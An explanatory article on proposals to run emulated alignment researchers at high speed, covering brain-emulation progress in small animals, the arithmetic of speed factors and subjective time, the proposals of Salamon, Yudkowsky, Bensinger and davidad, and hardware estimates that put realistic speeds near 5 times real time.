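# Emulated alignment researchers and the speeds at which they could realistically run

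## Brain emulation, speed factors and subjective time

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for running a particular brain as software. Scientists would scan the brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that runs the same internal processes, so that it thinks and behaves as the original did. Nobody has done this for a human. Several writers on AI safety have proposed emulating researchers they trust and running the emulations much faster than a biological brain, so that decades of work would fit into weeks or months of ordinary time.

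The proposed emulations would do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Many advocates of this research expect AGI (AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work that people do) within years, and they doubt that present methods will hold for systems more capable than the people checking them. On that view, researchers' main shortage is time, and a fast emulation would have more subjective time to work before AGI arrives. How much more depends on its speed. The proposals assume speeds up to 10,000 times that of a human, while a detailed 2026 estimate for clusters of graphics chips is about 5 times.

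### Emulation and simulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, takes its definitions of simulation and emulation from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. A simulation produces the same outputs as its target, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation does this by computing the same internal causes and effects, at a chosen level of biological detail, so that it behaves like the original for the same reasons.

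A large language model trained on someone's diary, for example, can write in the diarist's style and voice the diarist's opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none. The diary contains far less information than the diarist's brain, so it is not enough to determine that brain's state. The alignment proposals use emulations because they require a researcher's judgement on problems the researcher has never written about, where a model fitted only to past outputs is least reliable.

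Most of the difficulty lies in choosing the level of biological detail, because nobody knows which details matter. Besides neurons and synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to each other), the candidates include direct electrical links between cells, non-neuronal cells called glia, and neuromodulators, which are chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole circuits respond. Definitions of brain emulation therefore differ in how much detail they require. The web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) requires a "minimal brain emulation" to have approximately all the neurons, an accurate synapse-level wiring map, a variety of cell types, at least a simple one-point model of each neuron, and timing as fine as the neurons' own firing. It defines "whole brain" as 95% of neurons across 95% of the brain's volume, while the full report requires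 90% of neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues add that a model can meet the minimum and still be a poor likeness, since accuracy is measured separately.

Schons (2025), in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, uses a stricter standard, the "biologically faithful" emulation, which adds neurons with several compartments each, interacting chemical signals, a virtual body, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in life. A model whose synapses never change could pass the minimal test, but a person emulated that way could not form lasting memories or learn. Such an emulation might hold a sensible conversation, but it could not spend ten years on a research problem, however fast it ran.

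### How far emulation has come in small animals

An emulation needs a map of the brain's wiring (a connectome), recordings of its activity, and a model that combines the two. Recording is the least developed of the three. By Schons's figures, the best single-cell recordings cover about 80% of the neurons in a larval zebrafish, 50% in the worm *C. elegans*, 2% in a mouse, 1% in a fruit fly and close to none in a human.

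The worm has about 300 neurons, and biologists have had its wiring diagram since 1986. But according to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, scientists have been trying to simulate it for more than 25 years with little success. A recent model, BAAIWorm, joins a simulated nervous system to a simulated body. Its sensory neurons receive input from a virtual environment, and its motor neurons drive muscles that bend the worm. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of "a specific behavioral regime", not a digital twin of the animal's whole nervous system, and Schons describes what it can do as limited and often inaccurate. One problem, as The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* explains, is that the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and come from different worms, which makes it hard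 to combine data on wiring, molecules and activity.

Research on flies has moved faster. *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience* (2026), a September press release on WebWire, announced a wiring map of the 166,700 neurons in a male fly's brain and nerve cord. Mineault (2026) explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that modellers usually turn such a map into a running model by treating each neuron as a unit that adds up its inputs and fires when the total crosses a threshold. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues gave all the neurons in a fly brain identical properties and set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain. Even this crude model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming. A wiring map does not contain the true strength or delay of a synapse, or the electrical properties of individual neurons,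 so modellers have to guess or fit these.

Fitting can hide large errors in a brain model. Early in 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, claimed to have "uploaded" a fly's brain, and published footage in which the brain model made a simulated body walk. In response, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington built what it called a digital sphinx by connecting a model of a worm's nervous system to a fly's body and training the connection by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The fly walked too. If training can make up for the wrong brain, walking is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models* quotes Shiu, by then Eon's head of engineering, conceding that the company's model was "not a full blown copy of a fly". Mineault makes the same complaint about the fly videos that circulated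 on social media that September, most of which do not run a full loop from the senses to the muscles.

The best answer so far to the sphinx objection comes from Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. They built a network of 172,433 neurons from a female fly's wiring, using the published parameters of Shiu's model and no training. They linked it to a simulated body with two fixed rules, one turning smells and approaching objects into activity in the sensory neurons and the other turning activity in the leg motor neurons into steps. Twenty simulated flies searched nine walled arenas for 32 sources of odor and reached 95% of them on average. This fell to 18% when the researchers shuffled each neuron's partners but kept the number and sign of its connections, and to 2% when they replayed the intact fly's leg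 commands with its senses off. The specific wiring evidently matters, beyond the number and sign of each neuron's connections.

The simulated fly still falls some way short of a living one. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways whose role in the living animal is known, and seven met criteria written down in advance. Two of those seven are steering pathways that would turn the simulated body in the opposite direction from a real fly. The emergency take-off signal reached its motor neuron only after the researchers manually added an electrical link missing from the wiring map. With the wiring unmodified, any odor activated about 68% of the cells in the fly's center for smell memory, compared with 5 to 10% in a living fly. To reach that range, the researchers had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its nominal value. *How far are we from human brain simulation* (Allen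 Institute, 2026) reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the fruit fly and the larval zebrafish.

Emulating a mouse is much further off. A mouse has about 70 million neurons, and the largest piece of its brain densely mapped at the level of synapses is a cubic millimeter containing about 120,000 neurons. In November 2025 the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* announced a model of the entire mouse cortex, running on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, with 26 billion synapses and almost 10 million neurons, roughly a seventh of the animal's total. The wiring came from the institute's databases of cell types and connections, not from a scan of one mouse, so the model could not carry any individual's memories or habits.

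The human brain has 86 billion neurons, and the largest volume of it mapped at this resolution is again about a cubic millimeter, or 0.00007% of the whole. Research groups have run models with as many neurons as a human brain, but these were tests of the hardware that used simplified cells and no real person's wiring. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), Stanford set out in November 2026 to train a "digital twin" of the human brain on five years of data still to be collected. A model trained to match recordings would be a simulation in the sense above, unless it also reproduced the processes behind them.

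### Speed factor and subjective time

The speed factor, written *s*, is the number of seconds of brain activity that a computer simulates in one second of clock time:

*s* = simulated time ÷ clock time

When *s* = 1, the emulation runs in real time, at the pace of a living brain. It runs faster when *s* is above 1 and slower when *s* is below 1. One of the human-scale hardware tests, on about 14,000 graphics chips, ran 120 times slower than real time, so *s* was 1/120 and each second of brain activity took two minutes to compute.

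Subjective time is the time the emulated person experiences, and it equals clock time multiplied by the speed factor *s*. A subjective researcher-year is one ordinary working year experienced by one emulated researcher, so *N* emulated researchers running at speed *s* for *T* years of clock time produce *N* × *s* × *T* subjective researcher-years. An emulation faithful enough to think like its original would presumably need sleep and holidays too, but it would get through them *s* times as fast.

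A century of thought is a convenient yardstick, and the table converts it into clock time for a single emulation that runs without interruption.

| Speed factor | Clock time for 100 subjective years | Subjective time in one clock day |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000× | 3.65 days | 27.4 years |
| 1,000× | 36.5 days | 2.7 years |
| 100× | 1 year | 100 days |
| 5× | 20 years | 5 days |
| 1× (real time) | 100 years | 1 day |
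| 1/120× | 12,000 years | 12 minutes |

Most of the calendar time saved comes from the first increases in speed above real time. If a problem needs a century of one person's thought, going from 1× to 5× saves 80 years, and going from 5× to 100× saves another 19. Going from 1,000× to 10,000×, a far harder engineering problem, saves 33 days. The speed needed to meet a deadline is the number of subjective years required divided by the number of calendar years left. If AGI is ten years away, the emulation has to run at 10× from the first day to finish the same problem in time, since at 5× it would get through only 50 subjective years. If the emulation only becomes available two years before AGI, it has to run at 50×.

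The right-hand column also gives the subjective length of a wait. A laboratory experiment or computer run that takes one day outside lasts 2.7 subjective years for a researcher at 1,000×, who needs other work in the meantime.

### Faster minds, more minds and better minds

Research can go faster by speeding up one mind, adding more minds, or using a better one, and arguments about emulation often conflate the three.

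Raising the speed factor increases serial speed, which is how quickly a single mind or program completes steps that must happen in order. Much theoretical work is serial because a researcher has to see why one approach fails before knowing what to try next. Learning a new field is also serial, since later material builds on earlier material.

Once a single emulation exists, its software can be copied, so a project with enough computers could run a hundred instances of the same researcher without training anyone new. One emulation at 100×, 20 copies at 5× or 100 copies in real time would each produce 100 subjective researcher-years in one clock year. However, the single emulation can follow one line of thought for a subjective century, while each of the 20 copies has only five years and each of the 100 has one. The difference hardly matters if the work divides into independent pieces, such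 as checking separate cases of a proof or looking for flaws in separate programs. If each result depends on the one before, most of the 100 copies will be waiting or repeating one another's work. Copies also have to spend time sharing their findings, and because they all began as the same person, they start with the same blind spots.

The choice between running one emulation faster and running more copies depends partly on hardware. A computer simulating a brain has to finish one slice of simulated time before it can begin the next, so extra chips speed up a single emulation only to the extent that they reduce the time needed to compute each slice. Once adding chips no longer reduces that time, the extra chips can still be used to run more copies.

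A faithful emulation has the abilities of the person scanned and makes the same mistakes, so running it faster does not help it see things the original would have missed or hold more of a problem in mind at once. If a researcher would not find a proof in a hundred years of trying, an emulation of that researcher running at 10,000× would do the same hundred years of work in about four days and still not find it. Its owners could try to improve it by altering the simulated brain, but each alteration would make it less like the person they knew, and that likeness was their reason for trusting it.

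## Proposals to run emulated researchers fast, and the argument behind them

Four proposals have shaped this discussion, and three of them come from people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that expects AGI to be disastrous unless somebody solves alignment first. The proposals differ on who would build the emulations, how many people to scan and what the emulated people would do. Two give a speed, and the other two only describe the emulations as fast.

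### Stretching a lead over rivals

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk from the early 2010s on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon began with an arms race in which one side is some years ahead. The United States, she noted, was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If a project with a similar lead in AI reached emulation first, and had enough hardware to run its people at a hundred or a thousand times human speed, it could use the lead for safety work. Four years would become 4,000 subjective years at 1,000×, 400 at 100×, and only 20 at 5×.

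Salamon thought emulated researchers could design AGI faster than living ones, so emulation would lead sooner or later to AGI or to some lasting halt in research. She thought that developing emulation first would probably improve the odds of a good outcome. Emulations of known people would have human values, and their behavior would be comparatively familiar. A project could also repeatedly start the same person from one saved state to learn how that person behaves in a given role before relying on them.

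Salamon also argued that emulations would keep pace with improvements in the computers they study. As chips improve, an AI program does more in each hour, while a living researcher still has only that hour to keep up with it. An emulation running on the same improving chips would speed up too, so to the emulation the computers would never seem to get faster. This advantage doesn't depend on any particular speed factor, but it requires emulations to gain as much from better hardware as AI programs do, which Salamon assumed.

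Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote the 2008 roadmap, used a higher figure in his 2014 book Superintelligence. He imagined an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed, which could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. He was illustrating how much speed alone could do, not proposing a plan for alignment research.

### Fifty researchers at 10,000 to 1

The same number appears in the best-known version of the proposal, which illustrates what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called a pivotal act. The term dates from 2015, according to *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*. *Pivotal act*, on the reference website Arbital, defines it as an action that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". Since about 2021, alignment researchers have used the term for good events that settle the outcome of AI development or drastically raise the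 chance of a good outcome.

Yudkowsky deliberately made the definition hard to satisfy, because people are tempted to argue that whatever they already work on is indirectly "relevant" to AI risk. A project that adds a little to something many others also contribute to, such as general mathematical progress, does not qualify. The article compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace a disastrous one. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal even though the game went on. Raising the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be very welcome but not pivotal.

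The concept matters most to people who want to start by building a limited AI, which is safer because it does only one job. That job has to be worth doing, and one of Yudkowsky's candidates is uploading researchers. He imagines an AI that follows instructions and can build molecular-scale machines, but that its makers have barred from modeling human minds in any detail. Its operators ask it for a device that scans human brains and runs them at high speed with as little simulation error as possible. The AI has to design the device without simulating whole human brains as tests. The operators then upload about fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal human speed.

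By the formula for subjective researcher-years, this gives

50 researchers × 10,000 × 1 year = 500,000 subjective researcher-years per calendar year,

or about 1,370 for every day on the clock. Each researcher would live through 10,000 years between one January and the next. Yudkowsky is explicit that this would not save the world by itself, since the fifty would still have to solve the alignment problem and might fail. What it would change is the race. Without emulation they work at the same speed as everyone else, and with it they have practically unlimited time to check their work. In his card game, this is the card that turns 10% red into 90%.

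The article gives no reason for choosing 10,000×, and its argument would also hold at a lower speed. The benefit it describes is "decades or centuries" of unhurried work in which each step builds on the last. Three centuries of work would take 11 days at 10,000×, but a project with a full calendar year available would need only 300×.

At 5×, however, the example does not meet the definition. In one calendar year, fifty researchers would produce 250 subjective researcher-years, as much as 250 living researchers, and none of them would get more than five years of consecutive thought. That would add a large laboratory's worth of work to a pool that many other people contribute to, which is the kind of contribution the definition was written to exclude.

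Arbital also lists uploading among potential pivotal acts, described more vaguely as running humans "at speeds more comparable to those of an AI". Under this wording, the target speed rises as AI systems get faster. The existential catastrophes it lists include a scenario in which a detailed brain scan reveals how the cortex works and somebody uses the discovery to build a brain-like AI with the wrong goals.

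### Thousands of copies to watch AI projects

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Andrew Critch objected to the idea of one institution planning a pivotal act. Yudkowsky's usual example of such an act was to "burn all GPUs", meaning to use an AI to destroy the graphics chips on which others might train a dangerous one. Critch argued that a laboratory known to have such plans would frighten its rivals into racing against it. He preferred to have several states and companies each carry out part of the change.

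Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied in the comments with a pivotal act that he thought would be less destructive than destroying chips and easier to align an AI to do. He suggested using AGI to build fast, accurate emulations, then running thousands of "very-fast-thinking copies of your best thinkers", though he gave no speed factor. The copies would monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened.

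This job differs from Yudkowsky's because copies can divide the monitoring of many projects among themselves. It therefore depends less on how long any one mind can think, although the watchers must react about as fast as the systems they watch. They also need the power to stop a project, which thinking fast would not give them. And since the emulations would belong to whichever group had AGI first, rivals would have much the same reason to be afraid as in Critch's example.

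### Davidad's uploading plan

The most concrete plan comes from David Dalrymple, known as davidad, who gave a talk in 2023 on how scientists with unlimited funding might upload a human before 2040. Jacob Lagerros then organized a written discussion, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), with davidad, Anders Sandberg and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI. For Lagerros, the appeal was that uploading would "simply" run alignment researchers faster, whereas most people want to slow AI down or make the researchers more productive. He compared uploading with OpenAI's Superalignment project, which planned to build an AI that does alignment research, and suggested that an uploaded human might come with a better guarantee of alignment than a language model.

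Most of the discussion is about what to scan. Davidad set out the usual argument that a scan can leave out most of the brain's chemistry. People react quickly, so neurons must respond faster still, and in that time a chemical can diffuse only across the gap at a synapse. Everything else must be electrical, and voltage differences occur only across cell membranes. He thought others overlook that a scan must also measure, along every neuron, the density of each kind of membrane protein that controls the electrical signals. There are many kinds, probably dozens that behave differently. He put the chance that this requirement would block the project at about 70%.

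He prefers expansion microscopy, which swells preserved tissue so that its small parts are visible under an ordinary light microscope.

- The brain and spinal cord occupy about 1,400 cubic centimeters. Swelling them 11-fold in each direction multiplies this by 1,331, to about 1.9 cubic meters.
- One microscope images about 10⁻¹⁴ cubic meters per second, so the job takes 1.9 × 10¹⁴ microscope-seconds.
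- Ten years is about 3 × 10⁸ seconds, so finishing in ten years takes about 600,000 microscopes.
- At $200,000 each, they cost $120 billion.

If the size and shape of a synapse predict its proteins, much faster X-ray imaging could scan a human brain with about $3 billion of equipment. To turn the scan into a running model, researchers would grow small clumps of human neurons, record their activity while the cells are alive, then slice and scan them, and train a machine-learning system to predict the recorded activity from the scans.

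These costs are for one brain. Scanning fifty different researchers in the same ten years would take fifty times the microscopes, or $6 trillion before any savings from mass production, so the plan leads more naturally to many copies of one person than to Yudkowsky's team of fifty. The dialogue also has no estimate of how fast an upload could run or what running it would cost. A reader, jbash, pointed out that the participants had assumed this part, and doubted that there would be enough computing power to run uploads faster than real time.

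Davidad was not relying on the plan. Lagerros recalled him comparing the likely result to H.M., a patient who could no longer form new memories after brain surgery. Replying to readers, davidad confirmed that he expected any upload made by a process he knew of to have this impairment. He added that he didn't think uploads would save the world even if they could learn, and that this was partly why he was not pursuing the idea.

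| Proposal | People | Assumed speed | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salamon, with Shulman, early 2010s | Not given | 100× to 1,000× | Design safety measures during a lead over rivals |
| Arbital (Yudkowsky), 2015 | 50 | 10,000× | Solve the alignment problem |
| Bensinger, 2022 | Thousands of copies | "Very fast", no figure | Watch AGI projects and intervene |
| Davidad, 2023 | Not given; scan cost worked out for one brain | "Faster", no figure | Alignment research |

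Neither speed in the table comes from a hardware calculation. The estimate of about 5× is from *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), which distinguishes two hopes for emulation. One is that emulations could be the first transformative AI, and better aligned than the alternatives. The other is that they could supply more trusted human thinking during a critical period. Salamon's talk appeals to both hopes, and the later proposals mainly to the second.

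### The argument in six premises

The proposals have most of their reasoning in common, though none of them sets it out in full. It needs roughly the following.

1. **An emulated researcher can run many times faster than life.** Salamon made this conditional on plentiful hardware, and Yudkowsky left it to the AI's engineering.

2. **That speed is affordable for a useful number of people.** Molecular machinery built by an AI would presumably make cost a minor matter in Yudkowsky's example. For anyone without such an AI, a project has to pay to scan each person and then pay for every hour that each copy runs.

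3. **Machine-learning systems cannot deliver the same work sooner.** This was easy to take for granted in 2015, when no AI system did research. It now needs an argument, because an emulation has to compete with systems that already exist, run fast and copy easily.

4. **Extra thinking time yields alignment progress.** The emulations must be able to learn, and the problem must be one that people can solve by thinking longer. Readers of the davidad dialogue disagreed about whether a century would be enough for researchers of ordinary human ability.

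5. **Emulated people can be trusted with the work more than AI systems can.** This covers both their honesty and the accuracy of the copy.

6. **They run early enough to matter.** Developers of AGI have to receive the results while they can still use them, and be willing to do so.

### Which premises can make up for one another

Not all six have to hold in full. The amount of speed needed depends on how many people run and how long they have. Let *W* be the total number of subjective researcher-years that the problem takes, and *L* the subjective years in its longest chain of steps that must follow one another. With *N* researchers at speed *s*, the clock time *T* is at least the larger of

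*L* ÷ *s* and *W* ÷ (*N* × *s*),

plus any time the chain spends waiting for experiments.

Suppose the problem takes 5,000 researcher-years, and its longest chain of work that must be done in order takes 100. Fifty researchers at 100× finish in one year, and at 5× they need 20. Running 1,000 researchers at 5× still takes 20 years, because adding researchers doesn't speed up the chain. If the longest chain is only ten years, 500 researchers at 5× finish in two. So money spent on more copies (premise 2) can replace speed (premise 1) to the extent that the work can be divided, and an early start (premise 6) can replace speed even when the work can't be.

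Even if premise 3 fails and machine-learning systems produce alignment research sooner and more cheaply than any emulation could, that research is useful only if somebody can tell whether it is sound. An AI whose goals are in doubt is a poor judge of research on how to control AI. If premise 5 is strong, emulated people may be trustworthy enough to be worth running as reviewers. But this works only if developers wait for the review, so either one developer must be far enough ahead to wait or an agreement must hold the others back.

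Another problem is that living researchers are at least as trustworthy as their emulations and need no scanning. Fifty emulated reviewers running at 5× do the work of 250 living ones, so the case for emulating them depends on good reviewers being scarce, or on some reviews needing years of continuous thought from one mind. A strong premise 5 can make up for a failed premise 3, but if premises 1 and 2 also fail, the argument only supports hiring more people.

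The substitution also works the other way. If AI systems turned out to be incapable of alignment research, they would not be an alternative to the emulations, and ordinary human reliability would be good enough. Nothing makes up for a failure of premise 4, because a thousand years of thinking is no more useful than one if it makes no progress. Bensinger's version is a partial exception, since its emulations would protect the world by monitoring other projects and could be useful without solving alignment.

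Some of the premises also conflict. Better chips would speed up emulations, but they would speed up AI systems too. Yudkowsky's route, in which a limited AI builds the emulations, avoids waiting for decades of neuroscience. However, an AI able to work out how to copy a human brain would have to be a very capable scientist, and its owners might ask why it couldn't do the alignment research itself. Critics of uploading as a pivotal act often make the stronger claim that anyone with the computers to run people at great speed could already run AI beyond the human level. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 12% chance of holding. That figure is too low to the extent that one premise can make up for another's failure, and too high to the extent that progress on one makes another less likely.

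*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* grants that an emulated human would be a mostly aligned AGI, but argues that work toward building one is still likely to do great harm. Salamon had already noted that emulation needs hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, all of which also speed up the development of brain-like AI. She said she was least sure whether emulation could come first. Some who entered the field for AI safety reasons have since wavered on premise 5 as well. In Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, a researcher recalls starting out in the hope that putting human thought and behavior directly into AI models would bring them closer to human values, but is now less certain of that.

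## How fast an emulated human brain could run on plausible hardware

Yudkowsky gave no reason for choosing 10,000×, but the economist Robin Hanson has argued for far higher speeds. In the chapter *Scales* of The Age of Em, his 2016 book about a society of emulated people, he compares signals in brains with signals in electronics. Human nerve fibers carry signals at 0.5 to 120 meters per second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, or 150 million meters per second, which is between 1 million and 300 million times faster. If signal travel time is what limits a brain's speed, an electronic brain of the same size could run at least a million times faster than the original.

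Hanson estimates that emulated neurons could also run about a million times faster than real ones. A real neuron usually takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest electronic circuits can switch in 1.5 trillionths of a second. A program that needed 10,000 switching cycles to work out whether a neuron fires would therefore finish in 15 nanoseconds. Hanson calls the highest speed at which an emulation's cost still rises roughly in proportion to its speed the "top cheap speed", and he accepts that expensive energy or cooling could push it below a million times human speed.

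### Why real machines fall far short of that ceiling

The million-fold figure covers only signal travel time and applies only to a machine no bigger than a brain. A signal in the fastest nerve fibers crosses 15 centimeters of brain in about 1.25 milliseconds. A computer with enough chips to hold an emulated human brain fills a large hall, and a signal takes about 0.67 microseconds to cross 100 meters of wire. The advantage for the longest connections therefore drops from a million-fold to about 1,900-fold.

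Messages between computers also have to pass through network cards and switches. On LineShine, a Chinese supercomputer used for brain simulation, one hop across the network takes 1.07 microseconds. A signal could travel 160 meters along a wire in that time.

Hanson's estimate for neurons also gives each neuron its own circuits, running at a rate that no commercial processor reaches. Nvidia's H100, a graphics chip widely used for AI, has about 17,000 arithmetic units running at just under 2 billion cycles per second. An H100 takes about 5 microseconds to run 10,000 cycles, so an arithmetic unit devoted to one neuron could run it at 4,000×. But with so many neurons, giving each its own unit would be expensive. In the cluster behind the 5× estimate, each H100 holds 4.3 million neurons, or about 250 per arithmetic unit. Dividing 4,000 by 250 gives about 16× for Hanson's illustration on that hardware,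 before any delay from memory or the network.

### Measured speeds

Neuroscientists usually report a real-time factor, which is clock time divided by simulated time. The figures here are speed factors, which are the inverse.

The longest series of measurements is for a model, published in 2014, of all the neurons and synapses under one square millimeter of cortex, roughly 100,000 neurons and up to a billion synapses. Like the fly models, it uses point neurons, which have no internal structure. The computer updates them at least every 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time. At first, one second of activity took several minutes to compute.

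Engineers then adopted the model as a benchmark, and *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth et al., 2025) collected the results. In 2018 the fastest simulation ran at 0.54×, on one graphics chip. A year later SpiNNaker, a machine built from many low-power processors to simulate neurons, reached 1×. In 2023 an RTX 4090, a graphics card sold for gaming, reached 3.7×, and a cluster of 35 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a single task, reached 20×.

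BrainScaleS, a machine at Heidelberg University, runs at 10,000× biological speed, the same speed as in Yudkowsky's example. Each neuron has its own analog circuit, whose voltage rises and falls as a cell's would, only faster, so the machine doesn't have to calculate what the neuron would do. But so far only a scaled-down version of the benchmark model fits on its wafer, a single chip the size of a dinner plate.

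Bigger models run more slowly. Senk and colleagues describe a model of 32 areas of the macaque visual cortex, each adapted from the benchmark circuit, as running far from real time. The mouse cortex model that Rin Kuriyama, Kaaya Akira and colleagues ran on Fugaku took up to 32 seconds to simulate one second. Anton Arkhipov, an Allen Institute investigator on the project, told GeekWire that this was impressive for the model's size and complexity, because very detailed simulations often run thousands of times slower than real time even when they are much smaller. The mouse model divides each neuron into hundreds of interacting compartments, and it ran slower than real time even though each of Fugaku's 7.6 million processor cores had only one or two neurons to simulate.

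*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2024) reports the human-scale hardware test mentioned in the first section, which simulated 86 billion point neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips. One second of activity took 65, 79 or 119 seconds to compute when the neurons fired on average 7, 15 or 30 times per second. The usually quoted speed of 1/120 of real time comes from the slowest run. Cortical neurons probably average one to five spikes a second, so 1/65 is a fairer figure. Even lower firing rates would not have helped much, since a straight line through the fastest and slowest results suggests that about 50 of the 65 seconds would remain if the neurons hardly fired.

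Lu and colleagues also simplified the simulation. They used steps of 1 millisecond, ten times longer than the benchmark's. They gave each neuron at most 1,000 synapses on average, although real neurons may have 10,000, and left out learning and the time signals take to travel between neurons.

Each chip did less work in the human-scale run than the RTX 4090 did in the smaller one. Each chip in the human-scale run held about 6 million neurons at 1/65×, equivalent to 94,000 neurons in real time. The RTX 4090 did the equivalent of 370,000, with steps ten times finer. Part of the gap comes from the human-scale run's older chips, which had only 16 gigabytes of memory each. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) attributes the rest to bottlenecks in memory size, memory access and communication rather than computation.

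| Simulation | Neurons | Neuron model | Hardware | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortical circuit, scaled down | Under 100,000 | Analog circuits | BrainScaleS, one wafer | 10,000× |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | About 100,000 | Point neurons | 35 FPGAs | 20× |
| Cortical circuit, 2023 | About 100,000 | Point neurons | One RTX 4090 | 3.7× |
| Mouse cortex, 2025 | Almost 10 million | Hundreds of compartments | Fugaku | 1/32× |
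| Human scale, 2024 | 86 billion | Point neurons, 1 ms steps | 14,012 graphics chips | 1/119× to 1/65× |

More recent work has improved scale more than speed. According to Futurism, a team at Germany's Jülich Research Centre has scaled up a network on the JUPITER supercomputer to 20 billion neurons, as many as in the human cortex. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a run of 86 billion point neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's nodes. It reports arithmetic throughput and how well the program used extra nodes, not speed relative to a living brain. The run sustained 24 quadrillion operations per second, about 1% of the nodes' peak, because the processors spent most of their time fetching small, scattered pieces of data.

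None of the larger models in the table can learn, which an emulated researcher would need to do from the first day. Feng and colleagues left learning out because biologists know too little about it to set the parameters for a whole brain. Senk and colleagues expect even the small circuit to run slower than in its benchmarks once learning is added, and say that researchers still cannot study such processes in larger models.

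### The calculation behind 5×

Nobody has run a human emulation, so any estimate of its speed has to be calculated. The most detailed calculation, in the 2026 memo, gives about 5×. The memo's author wrote the main text with an AI model's help and says that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote most of the appendices. The appendices contain most of the inputs, so they need checking.

The emulation is memory-bound, meaning that the amount of data to be stored determines how many chips it needs, even if fewer could do the arithmetic. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, which take up 2.7 petabytes at 16 bytes each. The extra data needed for learning raises the total to about 5 petabytes. Storing most of the numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 reduces this to 3.5 petabytes, and deleting the weakest synapses, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain model, reduces it to about 2. An H100 has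 80 gigabytes of memory, so the emulation requires about 25,000 of them, which the author rounds to 20,000. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a human-scale model requires 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, and they also identify memory capacity and the links between chips as the main bottlenecks.

Speed depends on how quickly these chips can finish each 0.1-millisecond time step, including exchanging spikes with each other. To run at *N* times real time, the cluster has to finish each step in 100/*N* microseconds, which is 20 microseconds at 5×, 10 microseconds at 10×, 1 microsecond at 100× and 10 nanoseconds at 10,000×.

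The arithmetic for the neurons takes up a large part of this budget:

- 86 billion neurons on 20,000 chips is 4.3 million neurons per chip.
- The memo's neuron model has five compartments and needs about 345 operations per step, so each chip does about 1.5 billion operations.
- An H100 can do about 130 trillion 16-bit operations per second of the kind that brain models need, so this takes about 11 microseconds.

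At 5×, neurons take 11 of the 20 microseconds available, leaving 9 for everything else. At 10×, only 10 microseconds are available, which is less than the neurons alone need. The estimate of "about 5×, and hardly 10×" is based entirely on this arithmetic, which is correct.

### Rechecking the inputs

The estimate of 11 microseconds for the neurons assumes that the chip works at its full rated speed and that 16-bit numbers are accurate enough. According to one of the appendices, a neuron close to its firing threshold needs more precision. With 32-bit numbers the chip does half as many operations per second, so the neurons take 22 microseconds and the cluster could not exceed 4.5× even if nothing else took any time.

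Synapses cause a larger problem. There are about 2,000 of them for every neuron, and updating all of them at every step would require moving 27 million terabytes of data per simulated second, as much as 9 million H100s can move in one second. The memo's estimate assumes an event-driven program, which avoids this by updating a synapse only when a spike reaches it. Between spikes a synapse's state decays along a known curve, so the program can work out the change since the last spike in a single calculation.

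Even then, if the average neuron fires once a second and each synapse reads and writes 64 bytes when a spike arrives, the emulation has to move about 11 petabytes per simulated second. If the savings that shrink the stored data from 5 petabytes to 2 reduce this traffic in the same proportion, each chip has to move about 22 megabytes per step. That takes 7 microseconds at the H100's rated memory speed of about 3 terabytes per second. But the synapses that one spike reaches are scattered around the memory, and the realistic rate for this kind of access is 10 to 30% of the rated speed, according to the appendices. At that rate, the synapses take between 24 and 73 microseconds per step, which is more than the whole time budget at 5×.

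Starting work on a graphics chip also adds a fixed delay. The software that reached 3.7× on the RTX 4090 launches four small programs on the chip in every step. Each launch took at least 2.5 microseconds on an older Nvidia machine, and Senk and colleagues conclude that this delay alone limits such software to around 10×.

| Work in each 0.1 ms step, with 20,000 H100s | Time | Highest speed if nothing else took time |
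|---|---|---|
| Neuron arithmetic, 16-bit | 11 µs | 9× |
| Neuron arithmetic, 32-bit | 22 µs | 4.5× |
| Synapse data at the rated memory speed | 7 µs | 14× |
| Synapse data at 10 to 30% of that speed | 24 to 73 µs | 1.4× to 4× |
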